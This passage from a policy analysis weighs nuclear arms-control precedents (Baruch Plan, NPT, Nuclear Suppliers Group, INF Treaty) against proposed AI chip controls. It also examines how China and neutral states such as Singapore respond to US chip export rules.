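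Baruch also wanted to punish violators without letting any great power use its Security Council veto to protect them. OSTI's *international control* recounts that an earlier American report, on which he based much of his plan, had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid implying mistrust of the Soviet Union. Washington and its friends dominated the council, so Moscow would have lost more than Washington by giving up the veto. Critics such as the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the demand was worthless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without a vote. In 1948 a US Senate committee acknowledged that all the great powers would vigorously oppose losing their veto over the use of force, so Baruch had lost much of his goodwill with Moscow over a demand that his own country would not have accepted as a general rule.

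The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on June 19 by reversing the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out supervision. Each state would punish violators on its own territory, and the veto would stay. This plan would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check whether others were building bombs. According to *SOVIET’S PROPOSAL*, a press report preserved by Papers Past, the Dutch delegate answered by listing earlier bans that had failed, from poisoned wells to dum-dum bullets.

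### Bikini and the vote

During the UN discussions, the US armed forces exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, on July 1 and July 25, to test their effects on warships. Truman had postponed the first test from May 15 because it clashed with the discussions, according to the National Security Archive (2016). Baruch spoke in mid-June, so the delay moved the first test from a month before his speech to seventeen days after it.

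The United States invited every country on the commission to send observers to the test. One of the two Soviet observers, Simon Alexandrov, told an American scientist that the purpose of the test was "to frighten the Soviets". Alexandrov was not a neutral witness, since he was in charge of uranium for the Soviet bomb project. Time reported that the Yugoslav press made a similar charge of "atomic diplomacy" after diplomats in Paris had watched a film of the explosion. James Conant, the president of Harvard and another government adviser, defended continued bomb production because he thought the Russians were more likely to agree to controls if the United States stayed strong.

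Gromyko rejected the American proposals in July, as a whole and in their separate parts. At the end of December, ten of the commission's members voted for a report based largely on them, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so the vote produced no agreement. Talks continued until 1949, the year the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

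The ten countries that supported the Baruch Plan included Brazil, Egypt and Mexico. The US nuclear tests at Bikini evidently did not stop these three from supporting it, but none of them had a bomb programme to give up, and many of the countries that are now neutral on AI were still colonies at the time.

### American conduct or Soviet aims?

Historians disagree about why the plan failed. Wu puts much of the blame on American diplomacy, arguing that US officials designed a system to be technically effective but gave little thought to whether the Soviet Union could accept it. She suspects they were moralistic, somewhat arrogant about American leverage, and overestimated how long the monopoly would last. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 review, cites work that similarly concludes Moscow refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement an American advantage.

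Other historians think Stalin would have refused almost anything. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables from his files. Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, so neither the plan nor the Bikini tests can have caused it. Hiroshima may well have, and critics of the call for an AGI Manhattan Project feared a similar reaction from rivals. In November 1946 Stalin approved an offer of permanent international inspection. This came after a Soviet scientific adviser had warned that his side seemed to oppose any inspection at all, and it looks more like an attempt to win the debate than a change of policy.

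Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. By the middle of 1946, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would also have revealed the locations of Soviet nuclear plants, which American bombers could then have targeted. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have been enough, and think success required a very different world, perhaps one in which Stalin had died in 1945 or the two powers had been equally strong.

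The second group has the stronger argument about the outcome. But American conduct was still relevant, as a remark by Gromyko forty years later shows. He was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and he added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons." That understanding was an inference about American aims, of the kind premise 3 describes. A scientist advising the Soviet delegation reasoned the same way in 1946 when he predicted that any international authority would in reality probably be American.

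### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, gives its parties very unequal rights. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons. All other parties must forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

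The two main sponsors of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union, were open rivals. The American stockpile had just peaked at more than 31,000 warheads, and the Soviet one roughly quadrupled between 1968 and the mid-1980s. Yet 191 states have joined the treaty. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

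Non-nuclear states got several things in return for forgoing nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article IV recognizes their right to peaceful nuclear technology and promises them the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming, but sets no deadline. Many governments probably cared more about the assurance that their neighbours would not get the bomb either. Some, such as West Germany and Japan, also had American protection.

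West Germany and Japan worried that inspections under the proposed Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would burden their nuclear industries and leak commercial secrets while American competitors went uninspected. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open US civilian nuclear facilities to the same inspectors. The offer removed a commercial advantage and made the treaty easier for industrial allies to accept, though it did not reduce the American arsenal. A president who wanted other countries to accept limits on their data centres could make nearly the same offer for US data centres.

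Other states could support the treaty without thinking that the superpowers were acting out of kindness. Mexico could believe that Washington wanted to preserve its nuclear advantage and still prefer a Latin America without nuclear weapons. It also helped that the two rivals sponsored the treaty together, because neither could easily use it against the other.

India found the bargain unacceptable. During the negotiations it had argued that countries with nuclear weapons should accept obligations matching those of countries without them, and should begin by ceasing to produce the weapons, but the final treaty didn't require this. Indian governments have called the treaty discriminatory ever since, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, who soon became foreign minister, attacked what he called nuclear apartheid.

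India had other reasons besides the principle. China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb two years later, and India had sought a reliable security guarantee without success. As with Stalin, it is hard to tell how much India was objecting to the terms and how much it wanted the weapon. But the unequal terms gave India a respectable argument that many countries with no interest in the bomb found persuasive.

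Membership also grew slowly. West Germany ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976. France and China, which the treaty allowed to keep their weapons, joined only in 1992, and Brazil joined in 1998.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

On May 18, 1974, India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. The following year the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada, all nuclear suppliers, met in London to agree on stricter export rules. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments.

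The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the closest of the four cases to chip denial. Its members keep a common list of sensitive goods and agree on the conditions for selling them, but each government issues its own licences. Since 1992 the main condition has been that a buyer not recognized as a nuclear-weapon state must open all its nuclear facilities to international inspectors. The group decides by consensus, but its rules are not legally binding and buyers have no vote.

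Developing countries soon called the nuclear suppliers' group a cartel. The NPT had promised them the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology, but the suppliers were meeting in private to add conditions that no treaty contained. Brazil was particularly aggrieved because the United States had cast doubt on its promised supplies of reactor fuel in 1974. When Brazil arranged to buy a complete nuclear industry from West Germany in 1975, Washington tried to stop the most sensitive parts of the sale. Brazilians noticed that an American company had hoped to sell them the reactors. By the end of the 1970s, Brazil's armed forces had begun a secret uranium enrichment programme.

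Calling the suppliers a cartel is not quite fair, since a cartel restricts sales to raise its profits, while the suppliers gave up sales and still sold ordinary reactors to buyers who accepted inspection. But their common conditions did stop exporters from undercutting one another, and the suppliers ruled on matters in which they had a stake. The group does well on the first of the four tests of neutrality, because its main rule concerns inspection, and on the fourth, because a buyer that accepts inspection can usually get supplies. It fails the second and third.

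In September 2008, after three years of American lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group weakened its own rules by making an exception for India, whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation. India agreed to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, to open the civilian ones to inspectors and to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. It did not join the NPT or stop making material for bombs. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted the exception almost to the end.

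The exception had some merit as a safety measure, because it brought more Indian reactors under inspection. However, the Bush administration also wanted India as a partner against a rising China, and American companies hoped to sell it reactors. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it. China, which had joined the group in 2004, later supplied Pakistan with more reactors, claiming that an older agreement covered them. An outsider could reasonably conclude that India got the exception because it was a large market and a rival of China.

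The group provides mixed evidence on premise 3. Targets believed the denials had commercial and political motives, and Brazil acted on that belief. But the denials continued for decades because the suppliers needed cooperation from each other rather than trust from the targets, and the United States and the Soviet Union both preferred fewer nuclear powers.

### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty

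Ronald Reagan ran for president in 1980 on a platform that promised eventual military superiority. On March 8, 1983, he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and two weeks later he announced a programme to defend the United States against missiles. Moscow feared the programme would let the Americans strike first. When new American missiles arrived in Western Europe that November, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on such weapons.

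On December 8, 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Both countries gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 and the Soviet Union 1,846.

The United States and the Soviet Union reached agreement despite Reagan's rhetoric. He softened his tone from 1984, but disowned the phrase "evil empire" only when a reporter asked him about it in Moscow on May 31, 1988, almost six months after the INF Treaty was signed and one day before it came into force. He never gave up the missile defence programme.

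The terms of the INF Treaty did more to persuade than the rhetoric around it. Both sides gave up all their missiles of the banned types, and each could count the other's as they were destroyed. Soviet inspectors kept a permanent watch at the gate of a missile plant in Utah owned by a private company, Hercules, and Americans did the same at a Soviet factory in Votkinsk. Opening a weapons plant to a rival for years is a fairly strong signal of commitment. But this openness had limits, although American negotiators had at first demanded the right to inspect suspect sites anywhere and at any time. When the Soviets showed that they might agree, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and defence contractors realized that the right would apply to their own sites too, and Washington retreated to a narrower rule.

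American reassurance was at most part of the explanation. Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and to remove American missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. He made the larger cuts, and in February 1987 he dropped his demand that Reagan first accept limits on missile defence. The same American offer had failed when Brezhnev was in power.

In 2019 the Trump administration withdrew from the treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile. The accusation was well supported, but Trump had also complained that the treaty left China free to build such weapons. Chinese officials therefore have a recent example of his being willing to leave an arms agreement partly because of China.

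### Words, terms and concessions

| Case | What the sponsor had said | What the sponsor gave up | Who joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | The bomb was a "sacred trust" | Its bombs, but only at the end | Nobody, as no treaty followed |
| NPT | Two superpowers openly competed in weapons | No weapons; civilian technology and a promise to negotiate | Nearly every state, but not India |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Exports must not help to spread the bomb | Some sales | 48 suppliers; buyers had no vote |
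| INF Treaty | The Soviet Union was an "evil empire" | 846 missiles and some secrecy | The Soviet Union |

On this evidence, rhetoric mattered less than premise 3 implies. Baruch's offer failed although he spoke of hope and sacrifice, and Reagan reached an agreement with a partner he had insulted. But none of the four cases exactly matches talk of AI dominance. Insulting a rival differs from declaring a wish to stay ahead of it forever, and the American officers who wanted "a position of paramount military power" in 1946 did not set the tone of Baruch's offer. A White House that puts dominance into executive orders gives its rivals more to cite against its treaty proposals than Truman's did.

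Agreements with unequal terms could still succeed, but they put off the states that mattered most. The NPT appealed to countries that had no bomb and did not much want one. India, which had both a nuclear-armed enemy and the skill to build a bomb, did not join. In AI, the state most like India is China, so the NPT's 191 members are better evidence of how a country like Chile would respond to an unequal treaty than of how China would. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites a similar warning from Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

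The timing of a concession seems to have mattered more than its size. Baruch offered to give up the entire American arsenal at an unspecified later date, while Reagan offered to give up a small part of a much larger one as the Soviets made their own cuts, with Soviet inspectors present. Gorbachev's own aims make it impossible to say how much of the difference in outcome was due to timing, but an American offer on AI would be safer if it followed the INF pattern, with both sides limiting their largest training runs on the same day.

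Premise 3 therefore holds in a weaker form. Governments do draw conclusions from a sponsor's record. Those conclusions matter most when the terms leave the sponsor ahead until it fulfills its commitments, and much less when both sides make concessions at the same time or when a state has its own reasons for wanting the agreement.

### Where chips differ from bombs

Scher and colleagues cite precedents for the articles of their draft AI treaty, but warn that a precedent shows only that such a measure can be carried out, not that it would be effective. The nuclear record may also make arms control look more successful than it has been. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification rules since the Second World War, but only two major ones for all other weapons.

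The most awkward difference from nuclear technology is that chips are commercial goods. Governments owned or paid for almost all nuclear technology in its first decades, whereas private companies design and make chips and sell them in huge numbers to other private companies. A nuclear exporter that lost a reactor sale in 1976 lost one customer, but a chip company shut out of a large country loses a substantial part of its business and has a strong reason to lobby for an exception of the kind that India got. Such exceptions can be profitable for the government too, as Washington has already shown by taking a share of Nvidia's revenue from China.

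International bodies are also poorly prepared to deal with companies. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) argues that organizations like the UN often oppose the direct participation of private firms, and that there is no political will to create an AI agency as elaborate as the one that inspects nuclear plants. The inspectors at the Hercules gate are a counterexample, but they only checked what left one missile factory. AI inspectors would need to know what was running inside hundreds of data centres, some of which hold many customers' secrets.

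The NPT's central trade would also be harder to repeat for AI. A country could give up the bomb and keep nuclear power because inspectors can measure whether uranium or plutonium has gone missing. The same chips, however, can serve a hospital or train a dangerous model. Limiting the size of training runs would partly separate the two uses, but a country that accepted the limit would still give up great economic value, which warheads never had. Zaidi and Dafoe add that additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a state has enough to survive an attack and strike back. They see no such threshold for AI, so a state that is behind has less reason to accept second place.

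The credibility of export controls also depends on which states impose them. The Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so Indians could call it a cartel but not an American plot. Chip export controls would look more like COCOM, through which the United States and its allies restricted Cold War exports to communist countries, unless China were among the suppliers making the rules.

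The long timelines of these precedents may be the hardest part to repeat with AI. The NPT took 24 years to bring in France and China, and even the INF Treaty took six years from Reagan's first offer to the signing, with a change of Soviet leader in between. Both periods are far longer than the American lead in AI, which may be a matter of months.

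## How China interprets US chip controls

Premise 4 is about what other governments believe, and the most important of these governments is China's. American talk of dominance can damage a treaty's prospects in Beijing only if it has changed what Chinese officials think. If they had already concluded from the chip controls that Washington wanted to hold China back, the talk has added little.

### The accusation came first

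The Commerce Department announced its first controls on AI chips on October 7, 2022. When a reporter asked about them the next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said the United States was abusing export controls to "maintain its sci-tech hegemony" and to "wantonly block and hobble Chinese enterprises" (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 8, 2022*, 2022). Two days later, Chinese experts in China Daily (2022) described the controls as part of a "systematic push to contain China's rise in technology". Both responses came while Trump was out of office and almost three years before the AI Action Plan.

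These reactions are the strongest evidence against the idea that talk of dominance made Beijing suspicious. Sullivan had spoken of an American lead before the controls, and Mao may have had his speech in mind, but she did not mention it. On October 13, five days after she blamed the controls on American hegemony, reporters asked her about a new White House strategy that promised "an enduring competitive edge" over China. The strategy supported her charge, but according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 13, 2022* (China's Foreign Ministry, 2022), she complained of a "Cold War zero-sum mentality" and said nothing about chips.

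In March 2023, Xi Jinping himself told a domestic political advisory body that Western countries led by the United States were containing, encircling and suppressing China. Chinese leaders rarely name the United States in this way, and he did so nearly two years before Trump made AI dominance official policy.

### Four years of the same complaint

In May 2025, four months after Trump's order on global AI dominance, the US Commerce Department warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate US export controls. China's commerce ministry replied on May 21 that Washington was "abusing export controls to suppress and contain China", according to The Star's *China slams US 'bullying' over new chip warnings*. The ministry also objected to "bullying and protectionism", and warned that anyone who helped enforce the American measures might be breaking Chinese law. The article's reference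 to American dominance in AI comes from the news agency AFP, not the ministry.

In July 2026 the same ministry appeared to reply to American declarations of dominance when it called US sanctions threats "a typical form of AI hegemony", in the English wording of Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). US officials had threatened to sanction Chinese companies for "distilling" American models, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. They suspected Moonshot AI of building its Kimi K3 model this way.

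In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), China's commerce ministry called what American officials had just done "a classic case of hegemonic behavior in the AI sphere". It accused them of a double standard, claiming that many US companies had distilled Chinese models too. It did not mention chip controls or quote any American statement of aims.

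Two Chinese ministries responded within a day to the November 2026 US rule on rented computing power, and neither referred to dominance. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called such measures "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Long-arm jurisdiction is Beijing's usual term for the US applying its laws abroad. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

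Guo also said that the United States had overstretched the concept of national security and abused export controls. Mao had said nearly the same thing on October 14, 2022, according to China Daily. Beijing's wording hardly changed between the two statements, even though the United States had gone from seeking a large lead to declaring global dominance and had begun approving sales of H200s to China.

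In November, both ministries said that the rule went against understandings between the two countries, a complaint that was not in the 2022 statements. The commerce ministry specified that Trump and Xi had reached those understandings. The accusation that Washington broke its word concerns American commitment more than American motives, so dropping the slogan would not address it.

### What an accusation is worth

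Beijing benefits from calling US chip controls containment, whether or not it believes the charge. The charge helps to justify subsidies for Chinese chipmakers, puts pressure on American trade negotiators and encourages neutral states to see themselves as fellow victims, and making it has few drawbacks for Beijing. Beijing might therefore say the same things even if it privately accepted the American security case.

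The ministries also use the same language for different measures. In April 2026, the foreign ministry answered accusations of intellectual property theft by demanding an end to "technological coercion", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). In October, it complained about an overstretched concept of national security after the US banned DeepSeek's models from government offices. Because the same complaint can apply to a software ban or a chip embargo, it reveals little about how Chinese officials interpret either.

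This weakens the evidence on both sides. If the wording is a formula, officials may have used it in 2022 without believing it, and they may have grown more suspicious after Trump's declarations without changing it. The 2022 reaction shows that Beijing did not need talk of dominance to allege containment, but the talk may still have done further harm.

The invented example of the observer who updates his beliefs about Washington shows how the harm could stay hidden. In that example, talk of dominance multiplied the odds by two thirds. Suppose that by the end of 2022 Chinese officials were only 5 percent confident that the US withheld chips for safety reasons. The talk would lower their confidence to about 3 percent, a change nobody could detect in a press briefing. But if the United States later accepted a costly restraint on its own companies, and this multiplied the odds by ten, their confidence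 would rise to only 26 percent, instead of the 34 percent it would have reached without the earlier talk.

China's actions are better evidence of its views than its spokespeople's statements, at least when those actions require a sacrifice. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese regulators had discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 after Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted", which senior officials found insulting. Refusing the chips meant giving up computing power that Chinese companies wanted. This is the clearest case of American rhetoric affecting Chinese behaviour over chips, but the insult may have been partly a pretext, because Chinese officials had also raised security concerns about the H20 and wanted customers for domestic chips. Lutnick had described selling chips as a way to make Chinese developers dependent, and Chinese officials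 could suspect the same motive behind a promise of chips in return for joining a treaty.

### What Chinese specialists write

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, reviewed the Action Plan seven weeks after its publication. Xiao (2025), in *Behind America's New AI Policy*, judged that Trump, like Biden, aimed to maintain America's technological leadership and win the global competition. She saw this continuity even though the plan was titled *Winning the Race*.

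An article in a Chinese-language journal is less likely to be written to influence foreigners, though Chinese scholars still work under censorship. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, Ding and Jiang (2025) examined how American military AI affects strategic stability between the US and China. They argue that Washington is bringing AI into its armed forces, and letting it spread from conventional to nuclear weapons, to preserve its military superiority and hegemony. They fear that this will make a pre-emptive nuclear strike more tempting and start an arms race. The article appeared early in 2025, so they probably wrote most of it before Trump's order on dominance.

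They advise China to strengthen its own AI-enabled forces, promote global rules for military AI, and look for common interests with the United States. They evidently think a state can attribute the worst motives to a rival and still negotiate with it, as Gorbachev's government did with Reagan's.

Chen Hong of East China Normal University does use the word "dominance". Writing about the November rule in Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, Chen noted that the rule exempted eligible American companies while tightening restrictions on others. Chen concluded that it was partly meant to serve American commercial interests and maintain US technological dominance. Chen inferred this aim from the exemption rather than from a speech by Trump, which supports the earlier guess that Washington would gain more by extending the exemption than by changing its vocabulary.

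Chen also attributed the rule to domestic pressure and "departmental power struggles". Chen did not see a single plan behind American policy, although Jervis's work suggests that Chinese observers would. Another analyst in the same article, Ma Jihua, came closer to that expectation, seeing a pattern of continual escalation in which Washington could relabel any normal channel of trade as a "security loophole".

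Some American language does annoy Chinese officials and state media, but mostly when it is about China. In June 2026, People's Daily Online (2026) accused American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry with "false narratives" while the two governments were preparing to talk. Chinese ministries made similar complaints in April and July. They appear to object more to accusations of theft than to American statements about intending to win.

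Beijing may also have become more relaxed about rivalry in general. It used to reject Washington's description of the relationship as strategic competition. In a May 2026 interview for a Chinese audience, translated by Pekingnology (2026), the scholar Jia Min said that officials now acknowledge competition more openly, provided that it stays bounded and manageable. Da Wei, a prominent Chinese expert on America, wrote in September that Beijing was more confident of managing it. Semafor's *Prominent Chinese scholar signals optimism over Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that a former head of China analysis at the CIA suggested Beijing had probably approved Da's essay, so it may have been a message to Washington as much as a scholar's opinion. A government that regards competition as normal can probably tolerate a rival's boast about winning, but would find it harder to accept a treaty that made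 the result permanent.

### When an American asked for a slowdown

The closest thing to a direct test of premise 4 came in September 2026, when Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development on safety grounds. He also wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" to give developers breathing room. China's foreign ministry answered that "narratives of threat" only disrupt global AI governance. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, who said China's government had rejected calls to slow down because it saw them as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance".

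This is what premise 4 predicts, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Wang was interpreting Beijing from outside. Amodei runs a company that restricts access to its models in China, and he does not speak for the US government. He also said he wanted China to stay behind, so Beijing did not have to infer his motives from Trump's speeches or export rules. The episode shows that a safety proposal fails in Beijing when its author ties it to a permanent lead over China, but nobody has yet tested an offer of equal limits.

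Chinese leaders acknowledge the danger itself. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a July 2026 speech in which Xi warned that AI was advancing at a "staggering speed" and called for measures to prevent loss of control. In an interview published in February in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told a People's Daily commentator that safety should come first. On November 16, the day Washington announced its chip rule, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that an intelligence explosion could produce AI with goals of its own that threatened human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) cites the China scholar Matt Sheehan's view that no outlet of such authority had used stronger language on the subject.

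MIRI wants a treaty and chose quotations that support one, but the warnings it quotes are real. They make Beijing a more promising partner than its statements on export controls suggest. Official statements accepting limits on chips for the sake of safety would count against premise 4, but these warnings fall well short of that. Xi called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, all of which China could have without any cap on training, and the *Qiushi* article does not call for slowing down.

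Chinese specialists who support talks with Washington tend to assume distrust and seek cooperation despite it. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argued for practical cooperation alongside competition. *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays on AI in both countries, reports that her centre has held fourteen unofficial dialogues on AI with the Brookings Institution since 2019. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a Beijing security conference in September that the two governments should "go ahead and build up" their dialogue on AI, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Such dialogue and cooperation do not require Beijing to believe that Washington is neutral, but chip denial under a treaty would require more trust, because China would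 have to accept the United States as one of the enforcers.

Premise 4 accurately describes how Chinese officials and many experts publicly explain the existing controls. It is only a plausible forecast of how they would respond to a treaty, and US talk of dominance explains little of the suspicion they have expressed so far.

### Is the race an American story?

American officials often justify the controls by saying that China is also racing for AI dominance. But Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, as concluding that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

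He doubts that Beijing is pursuing a permanent lead in AI, though he does not deny that China wants to lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as finding it plausible that the leading country could at some point make its advantage permanent.

Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet appear to be racing, citing three kinds of evidence. Neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded nuclear weapons. China does not talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. And American technology companies do much of the lobbying for policies to beat China, which resembles earlier cases where groups exaggerated a foreign threat because they had privileged information and something to gain.

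The evidence about lobbying is the weakest, since a company can profit from a real threat. Public silence is not conclusive either, because the Chinese government keeps so much secret. It is more persuasive that leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, which American competitors can download. A government racing for a decisive advantage would probably have stopped the companies from publishing them.

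One counterargument is that China pursues AI leadership for its own reasons and has said so since its 2017 plan. China published a global action plan for AI in July 2025, days after the US published its own plan, and Semafor's *China unveils its own AI action plan* (2025) quoted an analyst who said that two camps were forming. Although China spoke of multilateralism and the US of dominance, Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* found the two strategies converging, with both governments trying to speed up AI use at home.

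Chinese companies have also become more open about their ambitions. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba and Meta among the established companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence. In the Chinese version of her September article, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026), Xiao notes that the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have recently spoken publicly about AGI, while stressing safety assessment and responsible deployment. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and has the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If so, they could be moving towards the dangers of superintelligence without thinking of it as a race for supremacy.

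Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026) rejects the comparison of AI development to a race and asks whether the leading powers can keep their rivalry from becoming "domination or permanent confrontation". Beijing Review is a state magazine for foreign readers, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in denying that there is a race. But according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That belief would make Beijing reluctant to accept a cap even from a country whose motives it trusted.

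Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right about the Chinese state, since there is still little public evidence that it has a programme to win lasting dominance through superintelligence. His description fits Chinese companies less well than it did a few years ago. The distinction matters for premise 4 because Chinese officials know what their own government is doing. If they know of no such programme, they will find it hard to believe that American controls are a defence against one, and containment will seem the likelier explanation. Rendall and colleagues add that the story of a Chinese bid for dominance could come true if Beijing decides that it has to race because Washington already is.

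### A China that needs fewer American chips

Denying a country chips gives it a reason to join a treaty only while it needs those chips. Chinese leaders were trying to end that need well before the 2022 controls. The government set up a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) notes that technological self-reliance was a priority in both the thirteenth Five-Year Plan, which began in 2016, and the fourteenth. China would therefore have had a chip programme by the time of a treaty, whatever Washington had done.

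The controls made self-reliance more urgent. Earlier research cited by Jin and colleagues found that the controls appeared to speed up the replacement of foreign technology with Chinese alternatives. Jin and colleagues looked for wider effects in policy documents, model releases, scientific papers, patents and activity on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They found that after October 2022 Chinese research shifted, relative to other countries' research, towards methods that use less computing power, such as compressing models, running them more efficiently and adapting them by changing only a few parameters. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules.

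They also counted "forks", copies of a public code project that developers make to build on. Around major US policy events, weekly forks of language-model projects associated with China rose by 0.143 per project, against 0.012 for American ones. The gap is about one extra fork per project every seven or eight weeks. It was widest around the export controls that directly limited access to computing power.

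The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Chinese developers turned to open models partly as insurance against losing access to American technology. The release of a popular Chinese model in the same weeks could produce a similar jump. China had also promoted open innovation since at least 2015, and both governments had supported open-source AI before the controls tightened. Jin and colleagues describe an association but do not claim causation. They did not measure how many chips China can make, which matters most for a treaty.

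China is certainly not self-sufficient in chips yet. If it were, its companies would have had little reason to rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, and its ministries would have had less reason to complain in November. Even Chen, who insists that the United States cannot stop China's growth, accepts that the restrictions make training more expensive. But better methods let Chinese developers do more with the chips they have, and open release lets other countries use the resulting models without the computing power to train their own. Both make withholding chips less effective, including when it is done for safety reasons.

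A domestic chip industry can quickly remove a country's incentive to comply. In the earlier example, a country that had lost its chip supply and had a 10 percent chance of getting equivalent chips elsewhere needed to be more than 60 percent confident that Washington would restore supply. If a domestic industry raises that chance to 40 percent, the country needs more than 90 percent confidence. At 50 percent, it has no reason to comply, however much it trusts Washington.

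The example counts only what a country loses by complying. A government that feared losing control of AI would also value the treaty's limits on everyone else. If that reduced the net loss from complying from half the value of the chips to a fifth, a country with a 40 percent chance of supplying itself would again need only 60 percent confidence. As China depends less on American chips, its reasons for joining would have to come increasingly from the danger that Xi and *Qiushi* have described.

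## How states outside the US-China rivalry respond

Even if fear of losing control of AI brought China into a treaty, the members would still need help from countries without frontier developers. Some of these countries host data centres. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast in October that Southeast Asia would hold about 75 percent of China's overseas AI computing by the end of 2026, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule* (2026). Chips can also be resold there and sent elsewhere. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales in 2025, but only 1 percent of the chips were used there, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. A treaty would depend on local officials to notice where the rest went. Neutral states also hold most of the votes at the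 United Nations, so their votes can make a treaty look like a common rule or a deal between two strong countries.

In November 2026, the US imposed the same rule on five neutral countries in the same week. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. If premise 4 is right, these governments will attribute the rule to American ambition rather than to concern about smuggling. The test is imperfect because Washington justified the rule by its own national security and did not claim to be protecting everyone. The replies therefore show how neutral governments treat chip denial, but not whether they would believe a safety case for it.

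### Five replies to one rule

Singapore offered the US the most cooperation. Its government called the country a "trusted international business hub" that does not condone companies using it to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). On November 17, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the government could facilitate checks by US authorities on companies in Singapore. He said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but acts against businesses that use Singapore to get around them.

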